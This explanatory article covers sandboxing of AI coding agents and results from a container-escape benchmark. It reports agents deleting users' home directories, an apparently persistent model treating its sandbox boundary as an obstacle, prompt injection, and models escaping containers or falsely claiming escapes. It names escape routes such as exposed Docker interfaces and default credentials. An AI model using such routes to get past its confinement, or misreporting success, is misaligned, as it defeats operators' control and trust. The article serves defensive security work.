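# Sandboxing AI software agents, and how their failures damage host hardware

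## What an agent sandbox separates, and what counts as damage

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command shell, which runs typed commands. Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, install packages and run tests, often on a developer's own computer. The host is the physical machine and its main operating system. Because a wrong command can delete files, leak passwords or stall the machine, operators confine agents in a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what the agent's processes can read, write, contact and consume. An escape occurs when a confined process gains access that the sandbox should have denied.

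Sandboxing is much older than AI agents. Web browsers use sandboxes to contain hostile pages, and malware analysts use them to watch a virus run without letting it infect anything else. With agents, nobody knows the commands in advance because the model writes each one during the session, partly in response to files and web pages it has just read.

An agent can ruin a machine's data, or use up part of a drive's life, while staying inside every limit its operator set, and an escape may leave the hardware untouched. People readily suspect an escape when a host crashes or dies during an agent session, but the failure does not by itself show that one occurred. Telling these cases apart requires first understanding how a model's text output leads to a change in a physical device.

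### The path of a tool call

A language model does not run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a scheme in which an application gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the requested operation and sends the result back as text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason, so one instruction from a user can lead to a long series of commands. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and not on the user's machine.

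If the model issues a command to delete a folder of old test files, the application passes it to a shell. The shell is a process, meaning a running program with its own memory and a user's identity. It replaces abbreviations, such as the tilde for the user's home directory, with full paths, then starts the deletion program as a second process. The arguments this program receives can therefore differ from the text the model wrote.

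The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, so they cannot reach the disk directly. For anything beyond their own memory, they must make a system call, which is a fixed entry point into the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, processes and devices. The kernel checks whether the user running the process is allowed to do what it requests. Docker, a company that makes container software, retells a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code ran a deletion from the top of a developer's Ubuntu file system. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for the system's own directories, but every file the user owned was gone. The kernel had applied its ordinary rule that users may delete their own files.

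Once the kernel accepts a request, it passes the work to a driver, the software that turns general requests into commands for one kind of device. The device's own software, called firmware, starts and controls it. In a solid-state drive, the firmware determines which memory cells to change. The result then returns through the driver, kernel and process to the application, and the model receives a few lines of text, which rarely include the condition of the drive.

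Most requests to a drive are plain reads and writes. Programs also need to send devices other commands, such as ejecting a disc, and on Linux they usually do so with a system call named ioctl. The kernel documentation's *ioctl based interfaces* describes it as the most common way for applications to interface with drivers. Each call includes a request number, which can be any 32-bit value that identifies an action for that driver. A number that requests a harmless action on one device may therefore request a drastic one on another.

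### Where the limits apply

An operator can stop a harmful request at several points on this path. A University of Vermont guide for Claude Code users distinguishes two of them. The agent program evaluates permission rules before a tool runs. The kernel enforces the sandbox's file limits while the command runs, whatever the command does.

The difference is large in practice, because a rule in the agent program checks only the text of a command, while the kernel restricts what the command can do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers. One of them had a language model propose ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands, collected from GitHub, and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A kernel limit applies however the command is worded,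 and it also covers any programs the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, when Codex runs a package manager or a test suite, those programs inherit the same boundaries.

Approval prompts are another separate control. OpenAI describes the sandbox as the technical boundary and the approval policy as the rule for when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Users tire of prompts, and many switch them off. The application always holds the model's request before running it, and Claude Code by default asked for confirmation at that point, so Docker overstates the case when it argues that an agent's reasoning and its execution are a single step with nothing in between. Prompts are still a weak safeguard. The developer in the October 2025 case had left them on, but the permission system did not detect how destructive the command would be once expanded.

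Automated review is now replacing prompts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In its comparison of isolation methods, Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on each action, not an isolation boundary, and still recommends adding a boundary for unattended runs.

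Users easily misjudge how much of an agent its sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program's own file-editing and web tools run outside the sandbox, under permission rules. Hooks (commands the program runs automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that supply extra tools) also run outside it, with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has configured it to exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. The settings determine who must approve the retry, and some allow it without anyone's approval.

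The boundary is different in Codex, whose sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands and is on in the default permissions mode. The local version allows no network access by default and confines writes to the active workspace. OpenAI says the cloud version runs in containers it manages, away from the user's host. A container is a group of isolated processes that share their host's kernel. Claude Code users can get a similar result by running the whole program in a container or in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. "Sandboxed" can therefore mean anything from a filter around single commands to a separate machine.

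Even a boundary around the whole program does not protect everything. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can alter the project's code. If a confined session can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can also add a hook that runs unconfined the next time Claude Code starts.

### Why an agent takes a harmful action

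The simplest cause is an agent misjudging what its action will affect. In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers gave the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one set aside for testing. A related cause is a well-meant action that falls outside the agent's task. Rashidi cites a measurement of such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and found that none of the access control papers in the survey dealt with them.

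Prompt injection differs because the intent comes from an outsider. An attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent reads them as part of its work and obeys them instead of the user.

An agent may also exceed a limit deliberately, in the sense that its actions aim at getting around the limit, even when its goal is ordinary. Anthropic defined a misaligned model as one that pursues a goal of its own, and said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Four months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures by an internally tested model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and monitoring. The newsletter thezvi read the episode as one in which the model treated the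 edge of its sandbox as another obstacle to finishing the job. On that reading, the model pursued the user's goal by means that nobody had allowed. Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with OpenAI's report, but it is less reassuring than it was before.

A sandbox can block a dangerous action without knowing its cause. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still execute a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents this, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. The cause does affect how hard an agent tests the sandbox's limits. An agent that attempts a deletion by mistake usually stops when the sandbox refuses. An injected instruction may exploit a specific flaw the attacker knows about, and a persistent agent may try one way after another, so a limit that has stopped many mistakes may still fail against either.

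### What counts as damage

Reports of agents "destroying" or "wiping" a computer often don't distinguish between lost data, a recoverable crash, accelerated wear, and a bricked or physically destroyed device. These outcomes differ in what it takes to fix them.

Lost data means that files are gone or altered while every component still works, and recovery depends on backups. A recoverable crash stops the machine, or freezes it until someone resets it. Unsaved work is lost, but the machine then runs as before. Accelerated wear shortens a component's life while the computer shows no fault. The cells of a solid-state drive, for example, tolerate a limited number of erasures, so heavy writing wears the drive out sooner. Manufacturers warrant a drive up to a stated total volume of writes, given in terabytes written (TBW). Neither a restart nor a backup reverses the wear.

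A bricked device cannot start, and its owner cannot recover it by ordinary means. Often only the firmware is corrupt, and a workshop with the right equipment can revive the device. Physical destruction, where a component has permanently failed and must be replaced, is less common than headlines suggest. A computer will also fail to start if an agent has deleted its system files, but this is a form of data loss, and reinstalling the operating system makes the computer start again. A user cannot tell which of these has happened from the failure to start alone.

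Deleting a home directory can do severe harm while leaving the hardware intact. In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository. The deletion command it ran listed three project folders, followed by the user's home directory. Willison (2025) recorded the case the next day, with Claude's explanation that it had included the directory by accident. According to Docker, the user lost documents, photographs and the store of saved passwords. Recovery failed because the drive had already cleared the freed space. The details come from one person's post, and Docker has an interest in the story because it distributes its own sandbox. The user wrote in the post's title that Claude had "wiped my whole mac", but nothing in the story suggests a damaged component, and the Mac could be set up again.

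Later cases follow the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an August 2026 test that correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete. The clean-up step then reused the same variable and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of the data from version control, session logs and other traces. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, which again relies on a Reddit post, reports that a Windows user lost a profile folder that same month when the agent mistook it for a misplaced backup. All of these were mistakes, and none needed an escape because the agents had permission to delete the files.

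### Routes to damaged hardware

An agent can harm the device itself by escaping its sandbox, by using resources excessively or by issuing a direct command. Losing files does not in itself count as harm to the device.

An escape gives a process powers over the host that the operator withheld, possibly including the power to rewrite firmware or change how a device operates. The escape does no physical harm on its own. Operators can strengthen the boundary by promptly fixing known flaws, reducing the number of parts the agent shares with the host, and keeping credentials that work outside the sandbox out of the agent's reach.

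An agent can cause damage without doing anything forbidden, by overusing what it is permitted to use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox has two layers, one restricting the paths that commands can read and write and the other restricting the domains they can reach. Neither layer limits the amount of use. A process with permission to write to one folder can write to it all day, and every write reaches the same physical drive as the rest of the host's data. The more immediate danger is resource exhaustion, in which a process uses up memory, disk space or some other finite resource until other work on the machine fails. Stronger isolation does not prevent this, because the agent stays within its permissions. The operator needs quotas, which Linux provides through control groups, a mechanism that caps a group of processes' use of processor time, memory, disk bandwidth and process slots.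 A bandwidth cap still permits a large total over months, so the operator also needs to track the total data written to the drive to manage wear.

A direct command can damage hardware without a sandbox escape or a large volume of activity. Some agents have legitimate access to a device, because the task involves a graphics card or an attached circuit board, or because the user runs the agent with administrator rights. A single request to a driver or an update tool can then change settings or firmware that the device needs to start. Rules about folders and web domains do little to stop such a request, and it would barely count against a quota. Protection comes from keeping the device and administrator rights out of the sandbox, and from checks in the device, such as firmware that rejects an update without the manufacturer's signature.

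These routes can combine, as when a process escapes and then sends a command to a device it could not reach before. Closing one route does not close the others. A virtual machine with an excellent record against escapes can still wear out a drive by writing to it, and a strict quota does not stop a single bad firmware update.

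## How processes, containers and virtual machines confine an agent

Designs for confining an agent differ mainly in how much of the host's software a confined program can still reach. Ordered from weakest to strongest separation, they are rules on single processes, containers, user-space kernels, virtual machines and separate computers. This order is based more on reasoning about shared parts than on tests. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a common benchmark. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines, but does not settle where the process rules built into macOS rank, because that depends on the attacker.

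### Rules on a single process

Environment managers such as conda give each project its own set of packages by changing where programs look for them. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as "Convenience, not confinement", because a program can reset the search path or write outside the environment.

File permissions, which the kernel enforces, do not protect a developer's files from an agent running under the same account, as the October 2025 deletion showed. Giving the agent its own account protects the developer's private files, but both accounts still use the same kernel, network and devices.

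Two Linux features can add limits within one user account. Landlock lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts to a list of files and network ports. A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process can make. Neither needs administrator rights, and a process cannot remove either limit once it applies.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a tool built for agents. Kernel rules enforce whatever the operator can decide in advance, such as which folders are readable. Other decisions depend on values that exist only when the program makes a system call, such as the address it wants to connect to. For these, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory once, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. If it approved the address and let the call continue instead,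 the kernel would read the address again, and another thread of the program could have changed it in the meantime.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a task. A package installation needs the network, but the tests that follow often do not, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. On the developers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Their comparison table lists about 100 milliseconds for a small virtual machine run by Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. These delays can add up because an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute. An operator who keeps one container or virtual machine open for a whole session, however, has the startup delay only once.

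Process rules are fast because the program still runs directly on the host's kernel, but this also means that a flaw in any system call the rules permit could give the process control of the machine. Wang and Zheng treat the kernel as trusted and leave kernel flaws out of their threat model. They also exclude side channels, which leak data through effects such as timing, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources.

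Claude Code's built-in sandbox also works at this level. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and it lets commands read files widely but write only in the workspace. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains the motive with data showing that users had approved about 93% of permission prompts and that the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, which are also the basis of containers.

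### Containers and user-space kernels

A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something that all programs on the machine otherwise share, such as the list of running processes, the tree of mounted folders or the network interfaces. A process cannot stop another process that is missing from its list. A container combines several namespaces with a packaged file system, called an image, and usually a default seccomp filter. An agent can install software and overwrite system files inside the container without changing the host's copies.

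*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. Many agents also need to build and run containers, which makes them harder to confine. An operator can connect the agent's container to the Docker service on the host, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this would give the agent full access to the user's environment. Running another Docker service inside the container either weakens the isolation or adds complexity that attackers can exploit, according to *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a user's post on Docker's blog.

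gVisor reduces what a container shares. It places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When a confined process makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles as much as it can itself, so the process no longer calls the host's kernel directly. The host's kernel still does the remaining work, but through a narrower set of calls. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw that is reachable from there.

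The extra step takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in one healthcare deployment it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and roughly 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer each request, so users would hardly notice the delay. A large software build that reads thousands of files could slow down more, and Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor does not reproduce exactly. Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. That code runs on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session.

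### Virtual machines and separate computers

The system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to stop the guest from accessing memory outside its share. A program that takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards for the guest.

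A microVM keeps this imitated hardware to a minimum. Firecracker, the microVM Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, emulates only a few devices and starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. The guest still shares the processor, physical memory and drive with everything else on the host.

Once a microVM is running, its overhead may be small. In the post on Docker's blog, one container build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a microVM. The post attributes the difference to noise and concludes that the microVM adds essentially nothing to build time, but a single pair of timings can't establish that. The post also describes half an hour spent on an incompatibility between one package and the guest's memory settings, which made a successful build look like a failure.

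A full virtual machine imitates a more complete computer than a microVM does, and can run a desktop or an unmodified operating system. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) follows a 2021 survey in treating the two as separate classes. A full machine is not necessarily harder to escape, because each extra device adds host software that a hostile guest can attack. Operators choose one mainly for what it can run, although it starts more slowly and uses more memory.

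Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because the typical user cannot judge a shell command in an approval prompt. The guest can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. In the first version the whole agent ran in the guest, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop to the host and left code execution in the guest. Corporate security teams found that the isolation also prevented their software from monitoring activity inside the guest. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

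An agent on a separate physical machine shares no kernel, processor or drive with the user's computer. Some developers keep a small computer, such as a Mac Mini, only for agents, and cloud services provide the same separation by running the agent's code on their own servers. Unlike the other designs, this one moves physical wear away from the user's computer. The user has to buy or rent the machine and move work to and from it. The machine is usually still on a network, and the agent may be able to use any password stored on the machine.

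### One package installation, in a container and in a microVM

When an agent runs "npm install", the usual command for fetching a project's JavaScript packages, in a container, the shell starts npm as a process under the host's kernel. npm opens a network connection through that kernel, which sends the traffic through the container's private network interface. npm then unpacks the packages into thousands of files, and the host's kernel looks up each file's path in the container's own folder tree. A file whose path belongs to the image goes into a temporary layer on the host's drive, while a file in the project folder that the user shared goes straight into the real project.

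Some packages include an installation script, which poses most of the danger because nobody may have read it. The script runs inside the container with the same limits as npm. It cannot access the user's home directory, but it can read any password that the operator passed into the container and make any permitted system call to the host's kernel. One exploitable flaw in the kernel may be enough to let the script escape the container.

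In a microVM, the same command makes the same system calls, but the guest's kernel handles them. The guest has no physical disk, so its kernel passes the data to a driver for a virtual one. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in virtio, a common standard for such devices. The driver puts the data in a buffer in shared memory, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and signals a program on the host. That program reads the queue, carries out the request, typically by making its own system calls to the host's kernel, and signals back. A hostile installation script that takes control of the guest's kernel must still exploit a flaw in the host program through this narrow exchange of buffers and signals.

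In both cases, the host's drive now stores the same files, and if the user shared the project folder, the packages are in it. If the user later runs the project's tests outside the sandbox, the packages' code runs with the user's full rights, even though it never escaped the sandbox.

### Openings for useful work

A sandbox that blocks every kind of access is of little use to an agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for sandboxes in which to evaluate agents and found some that ran Python code safely but blocked the internet or the file system, so it built its own tools. Designers therefore have to choose which kinds of access to allow and how to secure them.

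Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel both use microVMs to confine coding agents on a developer's own computer. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a microVM with its own Linux kernel and its own Docker service, so the agent can build containers without reaching the host's Docker service. The agent can obtain administrator rights inside the guest, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. SideKernel, Prasakis's practicum project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, supports only Macs and Claude Code. It uses Apple's virtualization software to start a new microVM for each session, with a ready-made minimal kernel and an Ubuntu file system. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary, regardless of what made it hostile.

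Shared folders are the largest gap in the confinement. When a user starts either product in a project folder, the agent can read and write that folder by default. Docker lists the files in it that can later run code on the host, including build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. Hooks do not appear in Git's ordinary list of changes, so a developer reviewing the agent's work can miss one. Hard links, which are additional names for the same file, also defeat limits based on paths. If a file outside the project has a hard link inside it, the agent can change that file through the link.

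Docker's clone mode removes much of this exposure by mounting the project read-only and giving the agent a private copy to work on, from which the user fetches changes. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files that Git ignores. A user can also choose not to share any folder. Claude Cowork has an intermediate mode that lets the agent write files but not delete them, which would prevent the simplest kind of accidental loss.

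Most designs control network access with an egress allowlist, a list of the destinations that a sandbox may contact. Docker sends all outgoing TCP traffic, including ordinary web requests, through a proxy on the host that checks the destination's domain but not the content. If the list includes github.com, which most developers need, the proxy cannot distinguish an agent that fetches code from one that publishes the user's secrets there. Sandlock can limit access to particular request types and paths on a site, but this works for encrypted traffic only if the confined program trusts a certificate that lets the sandbox read its messages. After files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own permitted address, Anthropic came to regard each entry on the list as a grant of every function that the domain offers. SideKernel has a switch that cuts off all outside traffic except requests to Claude,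 and the user cannot add other destinations.

An agent also needs credentials, at least for its model provider. Both products keep the key on the host, where a proxy inserts it into outgoing requests, so a hostile program in the guest cannot copy it. The only exception in SideKernel is a first login made inside the sandbox, after which SideKernel moves the credential to the Mac's keychain and deletes the guest's copy. Programs in the guest can still use a key that stays on the host. By default, Docker also forwards requests to the user's SSH key manager, the program that holds keys for logging in to other computers, and any process in the sandbox can use it to authenticate or sign something.

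In Docker Sandboxes, a confined process can write text to the host's clipboard but cannot read the text already there, and Docker advises users to check the clipboard before pasting. SideKernel allows copying in both directions. It also automatically makes any network service the agent starts available on the host. That service may be malicious, and Prasakis lists this as an accepted risk. In Docker's design too, local MCP servers, the helper programs described earlier, run on the host. SideKernel's guest runs Linux, so an agent in it cannot test a native Mac application.

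With passthrough, the hypervisor gives a guest direct control of a physical device, such as a network card. The guest's driver then sends commands to the device without a host driver in between. This makes the device faster, but the host can no longer screen each command. Some network cards can be divided into virtual functions, so that a guest controls one function rather than the whole card.

### How many users run a sandbox

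Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in an isolation environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so. Of the 35, 21 said they had never considered it and 9 said the benefit did not seem worth the effort. The 33 current and former users complained most often about getting network ports to work and setting up their tools again from nothing (eight people each), followed by sharing files (seven). Only four said the sandbox was slow. Differences of milliseconds in start-up time may therefore matter less to adoption than the comparisons between tools suggest.

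The figures are rough. Prasakis concludes that real adoption is probably well below 38.2%, because the respondents came from a personal network, a Zurich start-up community and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security. But the survey's wording may have made the figure too low. Seven of the people who said they had never used an isolation environment explained that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or just under half, although the survey does not show whether they had turned the built-in sandbox on.

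Prasakis then compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 tests of convenience, such as whether a user can paste an image or keep installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The developer of one of the five products designed and scored the tests. Each test counted equally and measured whether a product could do something, not how easily. The results are not evidence about security, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

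### Airlock's paired virtual machines

All these designs depend on a guard, such as a supervisor, a proxy or a hypervisor. If the agent takes over the system the guard runs on, the guard can no longer enforce its rules. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork would still work against an agent with full administrator rights in the guest. The other four depend on the guest's own kernel.

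Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, built Airlock to protect an agent's supervisor even when both the agent's system and the host are hostile. Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and a processor feature hides each machine's memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The agent's machine has only two devices for outside contact, one for network connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both. Before the agent starts, trusted firmware removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. The firmware also carries the signals between the two machines. An agent that controls its own kernel therefore still has to send every file and network request to the supervisor.

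The supervisor checks each request against the user's policy and logs it. It also holds the real credentials. The agent receives fake ones, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

The researchers measured the performance loss on one development board, a Radxa Rock 5B+. They summarize it as under 15% for file-system performance and for the delay of small network messages, and at least half for network bandwidth. In the detailed results, Airlock was 12% faster than the ordinary arrangement for the smallest messages. File operations lost at most 14% of their speed, except when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing. Throughput then fell by 35%, and the typical delay rose to two and a half times the baseline. Databases often write this way, so a data-heavy task could slow down more than the summary suggests.

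The bandwidth loss of 51% to 70% applies to the internal channel between the two machines, which still carried at least 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card can carry to the outside. In 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Waiting for the model took up most of that time. The local work slowed by a third, so with a faster model the overhead would be a larger share of the total time.

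Airlock depends on an Arm processor feature that the board lacks. The researchers emulated it in software because no commercial processor with the feature was available to them. They expect Airlock to perform better on real hardware, but nobody has tested this yet. They also acknowledge that the design does not prevent denial of service, and that a hostile agent and host could still signal to each other through timing or shared parts of the processor. The supervisor's machine and the firmware must also be free of exploitable flaws.

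### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project, proposes scoring seven layers of protection separately so that such different designs can be compared. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* presents the scheme to a wider audience. The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments for programmers and their agents, and so has a commercial interest in how customers judge such products.

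Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing enforces a limit. At 1, the limit works only if the confined program complies, as with a proxy setting that the program can ignore. At 2, software enforces the limit and the program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces the limit and nothing can undo it once it applies. At 4, the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a guest has no network device. A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely an operator can adjust the control.

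The project's own strength scores for two products show how uneven protection can be. E2B is a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs. The Claude Code scores are for the version that runs on a user's own computer. A dash means the project gives no score for that layer.

| Layer | What it covers | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Separation of the agent from the host | 4 | 3 |
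| 2. Resource limits | Use of processor, memory and disk | 4 | – |
| 3. File-system boundary | What the agent can read, write and delete | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Network boundary | What the agent can contact | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Credential management | Whether the agent can see or leak secrets | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Action governance | Control of destructive operations | – | 2 |
| 7. Observability and audit | Records of what the agent did | 1 | 2 |

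Under the scheme's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if layers 3, 4 and 5 each score at least 2. Both products fail on credentials. E2B gets the top score for isolation, but an agent in it can read the secrets the operator passes in. According to the project, the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and gives a false sense of security.

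The scores need checking because, as TechRadar notes, nearly all of them come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests, and the project marks its first version as awaiting community review. A single score also does not show how much of an agent a limit covers. Claude Code scores 3 for its file-system boundary, even though its sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The TechRadar article also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the seventh layer does not measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

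The project recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This works only if both products cover the same processes, and it can still leave a layer uncovered. For example, the project's suggested pairing for a local machine, Claude Code with a tool called nono, scores at least 2 at every layer except resource limits, which neither product covers. None of the seven layers deals specifically with physical devices, so a sandbox could score well on all of them and still give the agent direct control of a network card.

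## How agents have crossed the boundary

Escapes by AI agents fall into three classes by cause. In the first, the operator misconfigures the sandbox, so it allows access it should deny. In the second, the configuration is sound, but the software that enforces the boundary, such as a kernel or hypervisor, has a flaw. In the third, the agent leaves through a service the operator deliberately allowed, such as a server that supplies software packages.

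Each class needs a different repair. Operators can correct their own configuration immediately. Fixing a software flaw usually requires a patch from its developers, who may not know about the flaw yet. An allowed service is hard to shut off because the agent needs it for its work, so the operator has to replace it, restrict it or monitor it more closely. A single incident can involve more than one class.

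### SandboxEscapeBench

The most systematic evidence on the first two classes comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of tests released in March 2026. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford and UK AISI used it to measure how well AI models break out of containers when told to try. They cite a 2024 hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model found Docker's control interface exposed on the test machine and used it to read protected files.

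Each test is a capture-the-flag exercise: the model must find and report a secret piece of text called the flag. The model runs commands in a container, the container runs in a virtual machine, and the flag is in the virtual machine's file system. A model that escapes the container is therefore still inside the virtual machine and cannot reach the researchers' computer. The researchers tell the model to escape, but not which weakness they have planted. Nobody monitors the attempt or tries to stop it, and in most tests the model has administrator rights inside the container.

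The 18 scenarios cover three layers. Four concern the orchestration layer, Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which creates and starts each container, and six concern the kernel. Eight of the 18 need no software flaw because the container has a permission or a connection to the host that it should not have. The other ten rely on published flaws in old software versions that the researchers installed deliberately.

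An expert graded the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes to two hours. Two other experts graded them independently, and the three grades for each scenario were always within two points of each other. The first round tested nine models. Each had five attempts at each scenario and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

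| Difficulty | Scenarios | Typical weakness | Success of the two best models, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | A permission or connection that the operator should not have granted | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | A less obvious excess permission, or a published flaw that takes several steps to use | 40% |
| 4–5 | 5 | A published flaw that takes research or deep knowledge of the system to use | 0% |

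The two best models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which escaped in 50% and 49% of all attempts. To reach those totals, they must have succeeded almost every time at the six easiest scenarios, all of which are plain configuration mistakes. The 40% at level 3 is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 56%. Smaller models did much worse overall, at 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Success rose steadily as the budget grew, and many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to try often.

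A low score does not prove that a model cannot escape. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, scored only 27%. In the transcripts, it used the language of refusal in about 46% of its attempts, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before its budget ran out. This is a simpler explanation for the low score than the researchers' suggestion that a change in training may have weakened the model's skills as an agent. An agent's claim that it has escaped is also poor evidence that it has. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failures, and in one attempt it submitted 94 wrong flags.

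While building the tests, Marchand and colleagues also found four unintended escapes. Two used the virtual machine software's default login credentials, which the researchers had not changed. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one in the test. Ordinary operators will probably make similar mistakes, since even specialists left default credentials in an environment built to study escapes.

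### Results that newer models have overtaken

The researchers revised the paper within two months of publication. They tested five newer models and allowed them up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. The earlier figures of 40% at level 3 and zero at levels 4 and 5 no longer describe the strongest models.

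The size of the improvement is less clear. The revised paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 scored 49% in the first round. The 56% figure matches 10 of 18 scenarios, so it may be the share that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, but the paper describes it as a share of attempts. Counted by attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 76 times out of 90, or 84%. Part of the gain may also come from the larger budget, which Opus 4.5 never had.

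In the longer runs, unlike in the first round, models crashed their own sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. The table gives the figures for the four newer models that the paper names.

| Model | Failed attempts, of 90 | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

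The researchers counted 75 crashes across all the newer models. In 18 of these, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel. In the other 57, the failure stayed within the container software or the shell. Many developers run agents in a container on their own computer, with no virtual machine around it. In that setup, the same attack on the kernel could freeze the host, even if the agent never escaped the container.

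These results measure ability under favorable conditions, because the researchers planted every weakness and told the model to escape. They warn against reading the scores as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended company. They also left hypervisor flaws out of scope, so the results don't show whether a model that escaped into the virtual machine could have escaped from that too. They recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which they cite, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program does not need.

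### Trail of Bits' attack on a virtual machine

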